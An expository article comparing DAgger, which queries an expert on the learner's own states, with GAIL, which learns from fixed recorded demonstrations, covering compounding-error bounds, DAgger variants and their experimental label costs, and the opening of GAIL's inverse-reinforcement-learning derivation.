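# Generative adversarial imitation learning compared with DAgger: learning from recorded demonstrations or from repeated expert queries

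## Learning from an expert, and what the expert's time costs

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, such as a person, a planning algorithm or another trained model. Engineers use it for tasks, such as driving, that people can demonstrate more easily than they can write as rules. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. According to Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, the feedback in reinforcement learning is a reward that scores what the program does, while in imitation learning it is the difference between the program's behaviour and the expert's.

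Two well-known methods require very different things from the expert. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), uses a fixed set of recordings and relies on practice in place of further help from the expert. Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011), repeatedly queries the expert about what to do in the situations the learner reaches. Which method is more practical depends on whether practice or the expert's time is scarcer.

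### A car on a track

One of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's tests will serve as a running example. In the 3D racing game Super Tux Kart, the program only has to steer a kart that moves at fixed speed around a track floating in space. If the kart leaves the road, it falls.

The kart's *state* at each moment is its position, its direction and what lies ahead. The program observes the state through the game image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Five times a second it picks an *action*, here a steering value between −1 and 1. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Each action is one *environment step*, one run of the current policy is a *rollout*, and the number of steps in a run is the *horizon*, T. A lap takes about 1,000 steps, or a little over three minutes.

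A policy is judged by the *reward* it receives at each step, and the sum of rewards over a run is the *return*. The theory below instead uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and assumes that each step's cost is between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π over T steps, and π* is the expert's policy. If π is the learner's policy, the *imitation gap* is the expert's expected return minus the learner's, which equals J(π) − J(π*).

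Nobody has written down the reward. Falls are easy to count, and the experimenters counted them to compare methods afterwards. But a good driver also steers smoothly and sets up early for a bend, and no formula states how to weigh one against the other. A person who can drive is available, and the learner has to get close to that person's return without seeing the rewards that make it up.

### Copying the recordings

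The obvious approach is *behavioural cloning*. A person drives some laps, the computer stores every image with its steering value, and a standard learning algorithm fits a policy that predicts the steering from the image. Each stored run is a *demonstration*. Formally, the goal is to find the policy with the smallest average error over the states the expert visits. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau recorded camera images and steering angles while driving Carnegie Mellon's NavLab vehicle, and trained a small neural network to predict the angles from the images.

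*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) reports that the learned policy fails three to four times per lap on the floating track, and considers the usual explanations. The policy is not too simple, since a linear rule is adequate for this track. Nor has it merely memorised its examples, since its error on recordings held back from training is close to its error on the training set. Ross and colleagues found no improvement as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and none contained a recovery from a mistake.

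Ordinary supervised learning, which fits a model to examples with known answers, assumes that the model's predictions do not affect its later inputs. This is true of a spam filter, since misjudging one message does not change the next, but not of a kart steered by a learned model. If the kart steers slightly wrong, the picture it receives a fifth of a second later is a little unlike anything in the recordings, which makes another mistake more likely. This is called *compounding error*. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes the same problem in a small drone trained to fly through a forest. Human pilots avoid trees early, so their recordings consist mostly of straight flight with trees off to the side. The drone's mistakes left it heading straight for a trunk at closer range than any pilot had, and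 its training data contained no example of the hard turn it needed.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a second cause of the same failure with a car at a yellow light. Suppose the policy's inputs include its own previous action. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so "repeat the last action" predicts very well. On the road, a policy that has learned this rule keeps braking after one mistaken touch of the brake.

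Neither problem has gone away with larger models. *DRAP* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning new tasks, starts from cloned policies whose small errors at each step still add up until the whole task fails. To counter this, it gives extra weight to the moments in the demonstrations when the physics would magnify a small deviation most.

### How much a small error can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast the damage can grow with the length of the task. Let ε be the average rate at which the cloned policy errs on the states the expert visits. Then

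J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The reasoning is short if the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Over T steps, the chance that the learner makes a mistake while still on the expert's path is at most Tε. A run with no mistakes is as good as the expert's, and a run with a mistake has a cost of at most 1 per step, or T in total. The learner's expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε times T, or T²ε.

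With an error rate of ε = 0.001 and a horizon of T = 100 steps, which is 20 seconds of driving, the chance of a mistake is at most 0.1 and the resulting loss is at most 100. Cloning's expected loss can therefore exceed the expert's by up to 10 units. If each mistake added one unit of loss and then left the car where the expert would have been, the figure would be Tε = 0.1, so compounding makes the worst case a hundred times larger. Doubling the horizon raises the two figures to 40 and 0.2.

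Ross and colleagues call the bound tight, meaning that some problems reach it. The errors have to come early for this to happen. For example, an average error of 0.001 over 100 steps could consist of a 0.1 chance of error at the first step and none later. If a car never recovers from that error, it loses all 100 steps one time in ten, so the expected cost is exactly 10. If the same error is spread evenly over the run, still with no recovery, the expected cost is about 4.9. That is about half as much, but it still grows with T² as long as Tε is small.

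How much harm mistakes do in practice depends on T, which Bagnell advises reading as the effective horizon, roughly how long one mistake can go on doing harm, rather than as the number of decisions. The game shortens this horizon by putting a fallen kart back in the middle of the road, but a real car in a ditch gets no such reset. If T is instead all 1,000 steps of a lap and ε = 0.001, the formula gives 1,000, which is the most any policy could lose, so the bound carries no information. Newer proofs give a milder dependence on T than T² under particular conditions, but the T² bound was the original reason for letting the learner drive during training.

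### Three things to spend

An imitation method can draw on three budgets, and much confusion comes from adding them together.

*Recorded demonstrations* are runs that the expert completed before training began. An *expert query* is a request, during training, for the expert's action in one state that the learner chose or reached, and the answer is a *label*. *Environment steps* are actions the learner itself takes, in a simulator or in the world, and they need no expert. Spencer and colleagues make the same distinctions when they ask how much a learner can achieve with stored demonstrations and a simulator if it may not query an expert.

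| Method | Recorded demonstrations | Expert queries during training | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Yes; they are all it has | None | None |
| DAgger | Usually a few, for a first policy | Yes, on states the learner reaches | Yes, to reach those states |
| GAIL | Yes, a fixed set | None | Yes, for practice against a learned reward |

Plain DAgger needs an expert label for every state in a rollout, so one lap driven by the learner takes about 1,000 environment steps and 1,000 expert queries. In GAIL, the same lap takes as many environment steps but none of the expert's time.

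The same number of expert labels can help a learner more or less, depending on which states are labelled. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) contains an unusually clean comparison, on a robot that has to fetch objects out of a pile. Cloning from 26,373 labelled states, all from runs under the teacher's control, gave 66.7% success. Increasing the total to 111,555 with more such runs raised success to 78.8%. When the additional labels came from states the learner had reached, the same total gave 90.7%. The teacher labelled equally many states in both cases, so the difference of 11.9 percentage points (95% interval 9.5 to 14.4) came from where the additional states were collected.

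Environment steps also use resources. In a game, they use electricity. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that attempts on a physical robot use up time and equipment, often need a person to supervise or reset the scene, and can break things. A method that needs less of the expert's time because it practises more may therefore still take up people's time.

Demonstrations can take more of an expert's time than queries. Thomas Dietterich and coauthors argued in 2012 that producing full runs can take substantial expert effort and is sometimes impractical, and they proposed asking about single, well-chosen states to reduce that effort. That seems right for a task that takes an hour to perform and a second to judge, but a short lap on a game console takes less effort to demonstrate than to answer queries about.

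### Why queries can be dear, or impossible

At one label every two seconds, the 111,555 labels in the object-fetching experiment would take a person 62 hours. *When and What to Teach* (2026), which deals with software agents that operate websites, identifies unlimited access to the expert as DAgger's basic assumption, and some later variants are designed to limit the number of queries. Counting labels can also understate the time an expert spends. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), a driving-simulator study, allowed 2,000 steps of expert involvement. For one method in which the human decides when to intervene, it counted every training step toward that limit because the human had to watch all of the training.

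Some versions of DAgger pass control back and forth between learner and expert while they collect data. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching makes the machine oscillate, which makes it hard for the expert to give useful corrections. In *Easy-IIL*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) replace the human with an automatic assistant for most of the data collection. The human gives one demonstration at the start, then steps in only when the task is close to failing.

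Giving the learner full control removes the switching, but the expert must then steer a machine that does not respond. In the forest, the pilot watched the drone fly itself and moved a joystick that had no effect on it. Pilots could easily choose between left and right, but without seeing the drone respond, they struggled to judge how far to turn and often turned too hard. A learner that copies such labels can get worse quickly. Pilots also reacted late because they could not know what the drone was about to do. Ross and colleagues drew a line on the video to show roughly where each command would have taken the drone, and replayed the footage at a third of its speed. This helped, but a minute of flight then took three minutes to label. Pilots also had to take control or force a landing to avoid crashes, so the data lacked some of the states closest to a crash, where advice would have been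 most useful.

The labels people give to a robot's recorded runs can differ from how they would control the robot themselves. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten students each spent about two hours teaching a robot arm to push one object clear of its neighbours. Each student trained two policies. For the first, they gave 60 demonstrations by remote control. For the second, which followed the DAgger approach, they gave 20 demonstrations and then used a mouse to label 40 of the robot's own runs on half-speed video. The demonstrations-only policies succeeded about 60% of the time and the DAgger-style ones about 40%. Five of the students later tried to reproduce their own remote-control commands through the labelling screen, and their labels matched the commands poorly, with a correlation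 of 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it.

This was a pilot study with one robot and one interface, and bad labels may explain only part of the gap, because the learner's own runs also reached positions that needed harder manoeuvres. The result was different in simulated grid worlds, where the expert was computed and made no errors. There, labels on the learner's states beat demonstrations when the policy was linear, and matched them when the policy was flexible enough to represent the expert. The object-fetching result above is therefore not good evidence that labels from a tired person using a mouse would add 12 points.

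Using a program as the expert avoids the problem of fatigue. In another test, on Super Mario Bros., Ross, Gordon and Bagnell used a planner that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each button press. But a query may still take substantial computation. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), a survey of learning to imitate solvers for planning and scheduling problems, warns that frequent queries can make standard DAgger computationally demanding, and suggests labelling a single batch of states when each answer is slow to compute.

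Sometimes the expert can't be queried at all, because the driver has left the company or the recordings come from an archive. The old laps don't show what the driver would do on a new one. Ho and Ermon assume this setting, in which the learner has samples of the expert's runs but can't query the expert and receives no reward signal.

### Comparing whole runs

With the expert gone, the learner can still practise, but it needs some way to tell whether its practice looks like the recordings. Checking actions one state at a time is what cloning does, and it misses where those actions lead. The *occupancy measure* records that as well. It is a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, showing how often a policy visits that pair, with later visits discounted:

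ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × [P(s₀ = s) + γ P(s₁ = s) + γ² P(s₂ = s) + …]

Here P(s₂ = s) is the probability that the policy is in state s after two steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later steps lose weight. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the car starts in the centre of the road on a long bend. The expert steers with the bend and stays in the centre. The learner holds the wheel straight, reaches the edge one step later and stays there.

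For the expert, ρ(centre, steer) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and ρ is 0 for every other pair. For the learner, ρ(centre, straight) = 1 and ρ(edge, straight) = 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.

The learner chose wrongly in only one of the states the expert visits, yet nine tenths of its weight is now at the edge, where the expert never goes. If each step at the edge costs 1, the expert's expected cost is 0 and the learner's is 9. For any cost function, the expected cost is found by multiplying each entry of the table by the cost of its pair and adding the results. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected cost under every cost function, including the one that nobody wrote down. Ho and Ermon also use the fact that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matched the expert's table completely would have recovered the expert's policy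 without querying the expert.

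## DAgger: asking the expert to label the learner's own states

DAgger lets the learner drive in order to collect the examples of recovering from mistakes that the recordings lack. For each state the learner reaches, the expert gives the action they would have taken there. DAgger adds these labeled states to the training data and retrains the learner before it drives again.

### The algorithm

Ross and colleagues start with an empty dataset D and any first policy π̂₁. Each round i then has five steps:

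1. Build the policy that will drive in this round, πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At every step the expert acts with probability βᵢ, and otherwise the learner's current policy π̂ᵢ acts.
2. Run πᵢ for T steps, one or more times, and record every state it visits.
3. Collect the expert's action π*(s) for every recorded state s, whoever was driving at the time.
4. Add the new pairs (s, π*(s)) to D and keep all the old ones.
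5. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D with an ordinary supervised learning algorithm.

After N rounds, the output is whichever policy in the sequence does best in validation, which need not be the last one.

In the kart game, the person drives the first lap, and the computer fits a policy to the roughly 1,000 images and steering values from it, which is plain cloning. The cloned policy drives the second lap and soon drifts to a part of the road where the person never went. The person then supplies a steering value for each image from the second lap, so the next policy trains on about 2,000 pairs, some of which match an image of the road's edge with the steering that leads away from it. On the third lap, the kart may get past that spot and go wrong somewhere else, and the person labels those images as well.

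Keeping the old pairs in step 4 helps keep the policy from forgetting the middle as it learns about the edge. SEARN, an older method, was unstable on Super Mario Bros. when Ross and colleagues ran it at a setting that replaces the whole policy in every round.

### How much of the driving to leave to the expert

With β = 1 in the first round, the expert chooses every action, so no starting policy is needed. Another reason, given by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) in *HG-DAgger*, is that an untrained policy visits states that no trained policy will visit, so labels for them are of little use later.

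After that, the simplest choice is β = 0. Another is to fade the expert out gradually, for example with βᵢ = pⁱ⁻¹ for some p below 1. The theory requires only that the average of the β values tends to zero over the rounds. That condition matters because even a little help can hide the learner's mistakes. At β = 0.01, the expert still takes about ten of the 1,000 actions in a lap. The chance that the learner drives the whole lap unaided is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so nearly all the data would come from laps driven partly by the expert, who will be absent after training.

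Ross and colleagues compared the two choices on Super Mario Bros., where a stage is about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Dropping β straight to 0 gave an average distance of 2,980. Halving it each round gave 3,030, the best result among nine rates of fading. Their explanation is that early policies often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, which filled the dataset with near-copies of one scene, and that an occasional action by the expert freed him. A slow fade, with p = 0.9, delayed learning so much that the policy was still improving when the experiment ended. Even the best of the nine rates improved the distance by less than 2%, which is a weak reason to tune β unless the learner gets stuck in this way.

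### Why one of the policies has to be good

Take a policy π that disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that π itself reaches. Imagine a run in which π drives the first t steps and the expert drives the rest, and compare it with a run in which π hands over one step earlier. The only difference is who acts at step t. If π picks the expert's action there, the expected cost is the same. If it picks another action, the extra cost is at most μ, the *recovery cost*, which is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end takes T such moves and turns the expert's run into the learner's. Adding up the differences gives

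J(π) ≤ J(π*) + μTε.

In the earlier example, with T = 100 and an error rate of 0.001, cloning could lose up to 10 units. If the expert can recover from any mistake by losing 2 units, μ is 2 and the new bound is 0.2. If the car ends up in a ditch and even the expert can't get it out, μ can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again.

The remaining problem is to find a policy with a small error on its own states, which is hard because every change to the policy also changes the states. Ross and colleagues solve it by treating each round of DAgger as a round of *online learning*. In online learning, a learner repeatedly makes a choice and sees how it scored on a test, and the test may change completely between rounds. In DAgger, the choice is a policy, and the test is the batch of states that policy leads to.

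After N rounds, let ε_N denote the lowest average error that any single policy would have had over all N batches. The learner's *average regret* is its actual average error minus ε_N, and a *no-regret* algorithm is one whose average regret shrinks to zero as N grows. Step 5 of DAgger, which fits a policy to all the data collected so far, is no-regret if the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that its graph curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount. The average regret then falls roughly as 1/N.

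The policies in the sequence, each scored on its own states, therefore have an average error of at most ε_N plus a shrinking remainder. At least one of them must do as well as the average. For that policy, the handover argument turns the error into a cost, and after a number of rounds proportional to μT, up to logarithmic factors,

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + μTε_N + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a term that does not grow with T.

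The theorem requires the expert to answer in every state the learner reaches, including states no expert would have entered. It also requires a loss that is bounded, strongly convex, and never smaller than the rate of disagreement with the expert. A deep neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the theorem motivates the use of DAgger for most of the robots described below but does not guarantee its performance on them.

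At least one policy also has to do well on the states from all the rounds combined, and ε_N can be larger than a cloned policy's error on the expert's states. For example, a rule that works in the middle of the road may work less well at the edge.

The formula assumes unlimited runs in each round. With a fixed number of runs per round, the simplest proof requires a number of rounds that grows with μ²T², though Ross and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis might make the dependence on T nearly linear. Even that would imply about a thousand rounds for a lap of 1,000 steps, ignoring constants. The proof is therefore a poor guide to how many labels to plan for, since the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

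### Labels spent in the experiments

Ross and colleagues trained the kart for 20 rounds of one lap each. After five rounds, or about 5,000 labels, it almost never fell, and after 15 rounds it did not fall at all. Cloning did not improve with more laps. SMILe, an earlier method that ends with a random mixture of all its policies, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. At five steps a second, 15,000 labels are 50 minutes of driving, a manageable amount of time for a person. These results come from only one track.

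On Super Mario Bros., DAgger used 100,000 labels, 5,000 in each of 20 rounds. A planning program supplied them; a person labeling five states a second would have needed more than five and a half hours without a break. The learner was a set of four linear classifiers, one for each button. The version trained by behavioral cloning often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumps well before it reaches one, so its recordings never showed what to do right next to a wall. DAgger's later rounds included many such scenes, each labeled by the planner.

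DAgger helps less when mistakes have less effect on later inputs. Ross and colleagues also tested it on recognizing handwritten words letter by letter, with the previous predicted letter as an extra input. Accuracy was 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. In this task, an early mistake changes only a small part of the next input, whereas in a game it changes the whole image.

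In the object-fetching experiment in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, including the learner's states in the smaller dataset raised success from 66.7% to 87.8% without increasing the total number of labels. When the dataset was allowed to grow, the first round of DAgger added 20.4 percentage points. The second and third rounds each required about 27,000 labels and added 2.0 and 1.7 points, gains small enough to be due to chance.

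*DreamVLA* (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot on four tasks, using 800 successful runs per policy. Compared with using only expert runs, replacing 600 of them with corrective runs collected over three rounds of DAgger raised the success rate from 0% to 54%, 54% to 60%, 57% to 69% and 0% to 18%. The extra expert runs therefore seem to have been close to useless on two of the tasks, but they worked nearly as well as the corrective runs on the other two.

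A clothes-folding robot in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) improved from 58% to 93% over three rounds. The 58% is for the policy before the extra training, so some of the gain may come from more data of any kind. In the same project, increasing the expert recordings from 30 to 120 hours raised success from 34% to 84%.

### When the expert is a person

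With β = 0, the person's commands have no effect on the machine, as the drone pilots found in the forest. Kelly and colleagues argue that values between 0 and 1 do not solve this problem. Control then switches at random between the person and the learner from one step to the next, which feels to the person like lag in the controls. People tend to respond with larger corrections, which is one way such switching can make a machine oscillate.

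A larger β gives the person more control and makes the early runs safer, since the half-trained policy does less of the driving. But at β = 1, DAgger is the same as cloning. Kelly and colleagues see no way to know in advance which intermediate value suits a task, or whether any does, and testing values on a real car is expensive and risky. In their driving simulator, β began at 0.85 and shrank by 15% a round, and DAgger's policies became erratic in the later rounds as the learner took over more of the driving. They suspect that the human's labels had got worse, though they did not measure this directly.

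Constant labelling also quickly exhausts a human driver, which limits how many rounds are practical, as Zhang and Cho (2016) note in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Automating the expert does not always remove the manual work. In one set of robot experiments in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), a scripted expert performed the corrections, but a single annotator first had to find the moment when each of 1,500 failed runs had gone wrong.

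### Handing over when a mistake looks likely

Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict, from the camera image, whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. While the network predicts no such difference, the learner drives and the expert labels nothing. When it predicts one, the expert takes over, and only those states enter the dataset. The expert's control prevents most accidents, so runs last longer.

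In a racing simulator with a scripted controller as the expert, SafeDAgger added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 labelled states over three rounds. Its policy then completed the test laps without leaving the road. Plain DAgger collected up to 390,000 states a round and improved more slowly.

The factor of 13 overstates the saving in labels. Zhang and Cho trained the DAgger policy on random samples of 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 states, so labelling only the sampled states would have required as many labels as SafeDAgger. The experiment does support the claim that states selected by the second network were more useful than states selected at random. However, that network also needs its own labelled examples before it can select states.

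*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second network with a *reach-tube*, a set of regions, one for each moment of the task, that are very likely to contain the expert's state at that moment. The expert takes over when the learner strays too far from the centre of the tube and returns control once the learner is well inside again. The learner may therefore act differently from the expert as long as it reaches similar states.

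Lemmel and colleagues count handovers rather than labels. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, TubeDAgger needed 84 handovers before the learner could do the task alone. EnsembleDAgger, which hands over control when several copies of the policy disagree, needed 109. LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger with separate thresholds for taking and returning control, needed 536. An appendix gives about 31, 66 and 316 for the same three methods. The ranking is more reliable than the ratios, because only the ranking is the same in both sets of figures.

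Fewer handovers do not necessarily mean fewer labels, since takeovers vary in length. TubeDAgger's final return on this robot was also the lowest of the three, at 9,135 against 10,197 for LazyDAgger and 10,790 for EnsembleDAgger. Building the tube took expert runs in batches of 512, which a program can easily supply but most people could not.

Uncertainty can also be a false alarm, because a robot's policy often appears uncertain when a task moves from one phase to the next, such as from grasping to lifting. *MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy made of several sub-networks and monitors the router, the component that chooses between them. The router's recent choices help distinguish a normal change of phase from a real problem. With the same amount of human control, MoE-DAgger reached 84% and 78% success on two tasks, 22 and 26 percentage points higher than a similar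 rule that ignored phases.

### Letting the person decide

Kelly and colleagues let the human decide when to take over. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the learner drives until the person sees it getting into trouble. The person then turns the wheel to take control, steers back to safety and presses a button to return control to the learner. Only the person's actions during takeovers become labels. Because the person has either full control or none, the wheel behaves normally whenever they use it.

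Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. Every policy started from 10,000 expert labels and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds, so the experiment compares how useful the labels are under each method, not how many labels each method needs. In simulation, HG-DAgger's rates of collision and of leaving the road fell faster and more steadily than DAgger's. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that the real-car test involved too little driving to be conclusive.

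The expert gives fewer labels towards the end, because a good learner needs few interventions, but still spends as many hours watching. Kelly and colleagues also rule out the method for tasks where a person cannot spot danger and react in time. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* notes that long stretches under the expert's control can take the machine far from the states the learner would have reached, which are the states DAgger is meant to label.

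Performance also depends on which parts of a corrected run are kept for training. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) trained a robot to fold a box and hang up a jacket. Its average progress through the two tasks rose from 6.8% to 69.8% after two rounds of training on the corrections alone, and to 79.8% when the training data included the complete corrected runs. Since the person has to watch the whole run anyway, the additional data takes no extra work from them.

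### Unfamiliar states and fixed budgets

In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), the machine again decides when to query the expert, but the engineer sets a target rate, such as 10% of steps. The learner consists of several policies trained side by side, and a state counts as novel when their actions disagree strongly. To check for risk, a separate network estimates how well things are likely to turn out from the current state. The thresholds for novelty and risk are percentiles of recent scores, so that the query rate stays near the target. In *ASKDAGGER*, Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025) criticize the method because this rate does not depend on how good the learner has become.

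Disagreement is an imperfect sign of novelty, because policies can also disagree where several actions would work, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) therefore uses distances between states instead of comparing actions. Its method, CRSAIL, queries the expert about a visited state only if the distance to the fifth-nearest labeled state exceeds a threshold R.

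They set R by conformal prediction, a statistical technique that takes a threshold from the ranking of scores in a calibration sample. They run the first cloned policy for a while without any labelling, then set R to the value that a chosen fraction α of its distances exceeds. With α between 0.93 and 0.95, the range used in the main experiments, nearly every state qualifies for labelling at first. The labelling rate then drops as labelled states fill the space. The usual guarantee of conformal prediction assumes that later states statistically resemble the calibration sample. A changing policy breaks this assumption, so α can adjust the labelling rate but does not guarantee it.

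Firouzkouhi and colleagues report up to 96% fewer queries than DAgger. They counted queries over a fixed number of environment steps, and plain DAgger keeps requesting a label at every step long after the learner has matched the expert, when an engineer could have stopped it. The table gives the average number of labels until the learner first reached 95% of the expert's return, with the total for the whole run in brackets. All these runs began with about 1,000 labelled expert states.

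| Simulated task | DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | CRSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 1,903 (15,545) | 175 (1,843) | 164 (254) |
| Pushing an object with an arm | 480 (2,000) | 490 (1,294) | 260 (708) |
| Hopping on one leg | 3,930 (10,198) | 1,514 (2,991) | 1,821 (2,928) |

Counted this way, CRSAIL's saving over DAgger ranged from 18% to 94% across the three tasks and five sizes of starting dataset. ThriftyDAgger did better than CRSAIL at hopping, where the expert tends to fall after a few hops and novelty is a less useful signal. On the pushing task, ThriftyDAgger saved nothing over DAgger by this measure, and when it started from 20,000 labelled states, only one run in five reached the expert's level. Each average covers at most five runs, which often differed widely. The experts were trained programs, which do not tire as people do.

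### Showing the plan first, and what a missed query costs

Luijkx and colleagues' framework, ASkDAgger, changes DAgger by asking the expert to review the robot's plan. It is for robots that already have skills such as picking and placing, and only need to learn where and when to apply them. When the robot's uncertainty passes a threshold, a screen shows the expert what the robot plans to do, for example which bolt it will pick up and where it will insert it. If the expert approves the plan, it becomes a training example with no further work. Otherwise, the expert can give a correct plan and, if the robot's mistake would have been the right response to another command, relabel it as an example of that command.

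They compared ASkDAgger with SafeDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and a version of it without these extra kinds of feedback. In simulated tabletop tasks with 300 training examples for each policy, ASkDAgger performed as well or better and needed far fewer demonstrations from the teacher, because approved and relabelled plans made up much of the data. Checking a plan still takes some of the teacher's attention, so the saving in time is smaller than the saving in demonstrations. The approach would not work for steering a kart, which requires five decisions a second and leaves no time to discuss them.

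Any rule for querying can produce needless queries, which waste the teacher's time, and missed queries, which Luijkx and colleagues define as cases where the robot carries out a wrong action and the task fails. ASkDAgger lets the engineer balance the two, for instance by setting the *sensitivity*, the share of wrong plans that lead to a query. In the simulated tasks, Luijkx and colleagues aimed for a sensitivity of 0.9, at which one wrong plan in ten goes ahead without a query.

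The system also queries at random, with a probability of 0.2 in these tests, because otherwise it could not measure how often the robot is confident but wrong. These random queries also catch some mistakes. If the threshold alone catches a share σ of the wrong plans, the threshold and random queries together catch σ + 0.2(1 − σ), so a target of 0.9 requires σ = 0.875.

The harm from a missed expert query depends on who controls the machine during the run. In CRSAIL, the learner completes every run alone and the expert labels some of the states afterwards, so a missed query leaves a gap in the dataset that the next run may fill. In SafeDAgger and TubeDAgger, querying the expert also hands over control, so a missed query leaves a failing policy in control of the machine. In HG-DAgger, a miss happens when the human expert reacts too late.

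Mistakes that the query rule misses can also persist from round to round. If a policy is wrong but its uncertainty is low, an uncertainty-based rule doesn't request a label, and without one the next policy is likely to be wrong in the same states. Random queries are one way to catch these mistakes, and ASkDAgger also gives extra weight in training to those they uncover.

### More training data from the same corrections

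*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* collects takeovers in the same way as HG-DAgger, without reducing the number of queries, and then generates additional examples around each takeover. It estimates, without involving the expert, how far the learner tends to stray from the recorded correction. It then places artificial starting points at about that distance and computes a smooth path from each back to the expert's route. The learner trains on these paths together with the real data.

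On a simulated planar arm that reaches between obstacles, with a planner as the expert, this method beat HG-DAgger by an average of 2.8 percentage points over five rounds, using the same corrections. It reached 87.5% after four rounds, while HG-DAgger reached 87.3% after five, so the extra examples saved about one round of the expert's time. Adding a fixed amount of noise worked equally well if one knew the best amount in advance, but the calibration removes the need to search for it.

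*WISER-RL* (2026) replaces the human expert with a GPT model. When actions sampled from the learner's policy differ too much from one another, the GPT model takes control of the robot for the rest of the run, and the result goes into the training data. The quality of the labels depends on how well the GPT model can do the task.

Expert corrections don't help if they come too late. In a more realistic simulation, where an arm had to reach a lever inside a cramped engine bay, *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* reports 58.1% success for HG-DAgger after two rounds, against 58.0% for cloning. Most failures were collisions within the first second, which left little for the expert to correct. With the added noise, success was 63.4%, but the standard errors on both DAgger results were four to five points, so the difference could be due to chance.

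## How GAIL gets a policy from recorded demonstrations

GAIL's learner cannot query the expert, so it must learn by practice what to do in states that the recordings don't contain, and it needs a score for its attempts. Ho and Ermon derived this score from older methods that infer the expert's cost function. They proved that the policy those methods produce can be found without first inferring the cost function.

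### Inferring a cost from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers from the expert's runs a cost function under which the expert's behaviour is best. For the kart, this function might assign a high cost to leaving the road and a low cost to jerky steering. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the inferred cost.

Recorded demonstrations never fully determine the cost function. For example, a cost of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish harmless ambiguity from ambiguity that matters. Doubling every cost is harmless because it never changes which policy is best. But two cost functions can agree in the states the expert visited and disagree elsewhere, and learners trained on them may then behave quite differently outside those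 states.

Ho and Ermon build on a version by Brian Ziebart called *maximum causal entropy* inverse reinforcement learning. Among all the policies that match the expert's recorded statistics, it selects the most random one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes this as the least biased explanation of the data. The measure of randomness is the policy's entropy,

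H(π) = E_π[−log π(a | s)],

where E_π adds up the quantity over a run of π, with later steps discounted, and averages over runs. An action chosen with certainty adds nothing to H. A fair choice between two actions adds log 2, or about 0.69 (all logarithms here are natural).

"Causal" means that H measures only the randomness in the learner's choices, given what it has seen so far, not the randomness of the environment. Without this restriction, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the method can learn policies that lead the agent toward unpredictable parts of the environment. Gleave and Toyer give an example in which an agent can reach a state worth 1 for certain in two steps, or take a one-step gamble that leads half the time to a state worth −100. The older, non-causal model treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose, with a small penalty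 of log 2. If the agent discounts the future heavily enough, the model predicts that it will gamble.

With costs in place of rewards, the whole problem is to find the cost function c that maximises

[ min over π of −H(π) + E_π[c(s, a)] ] − E_E[c(s, a)].

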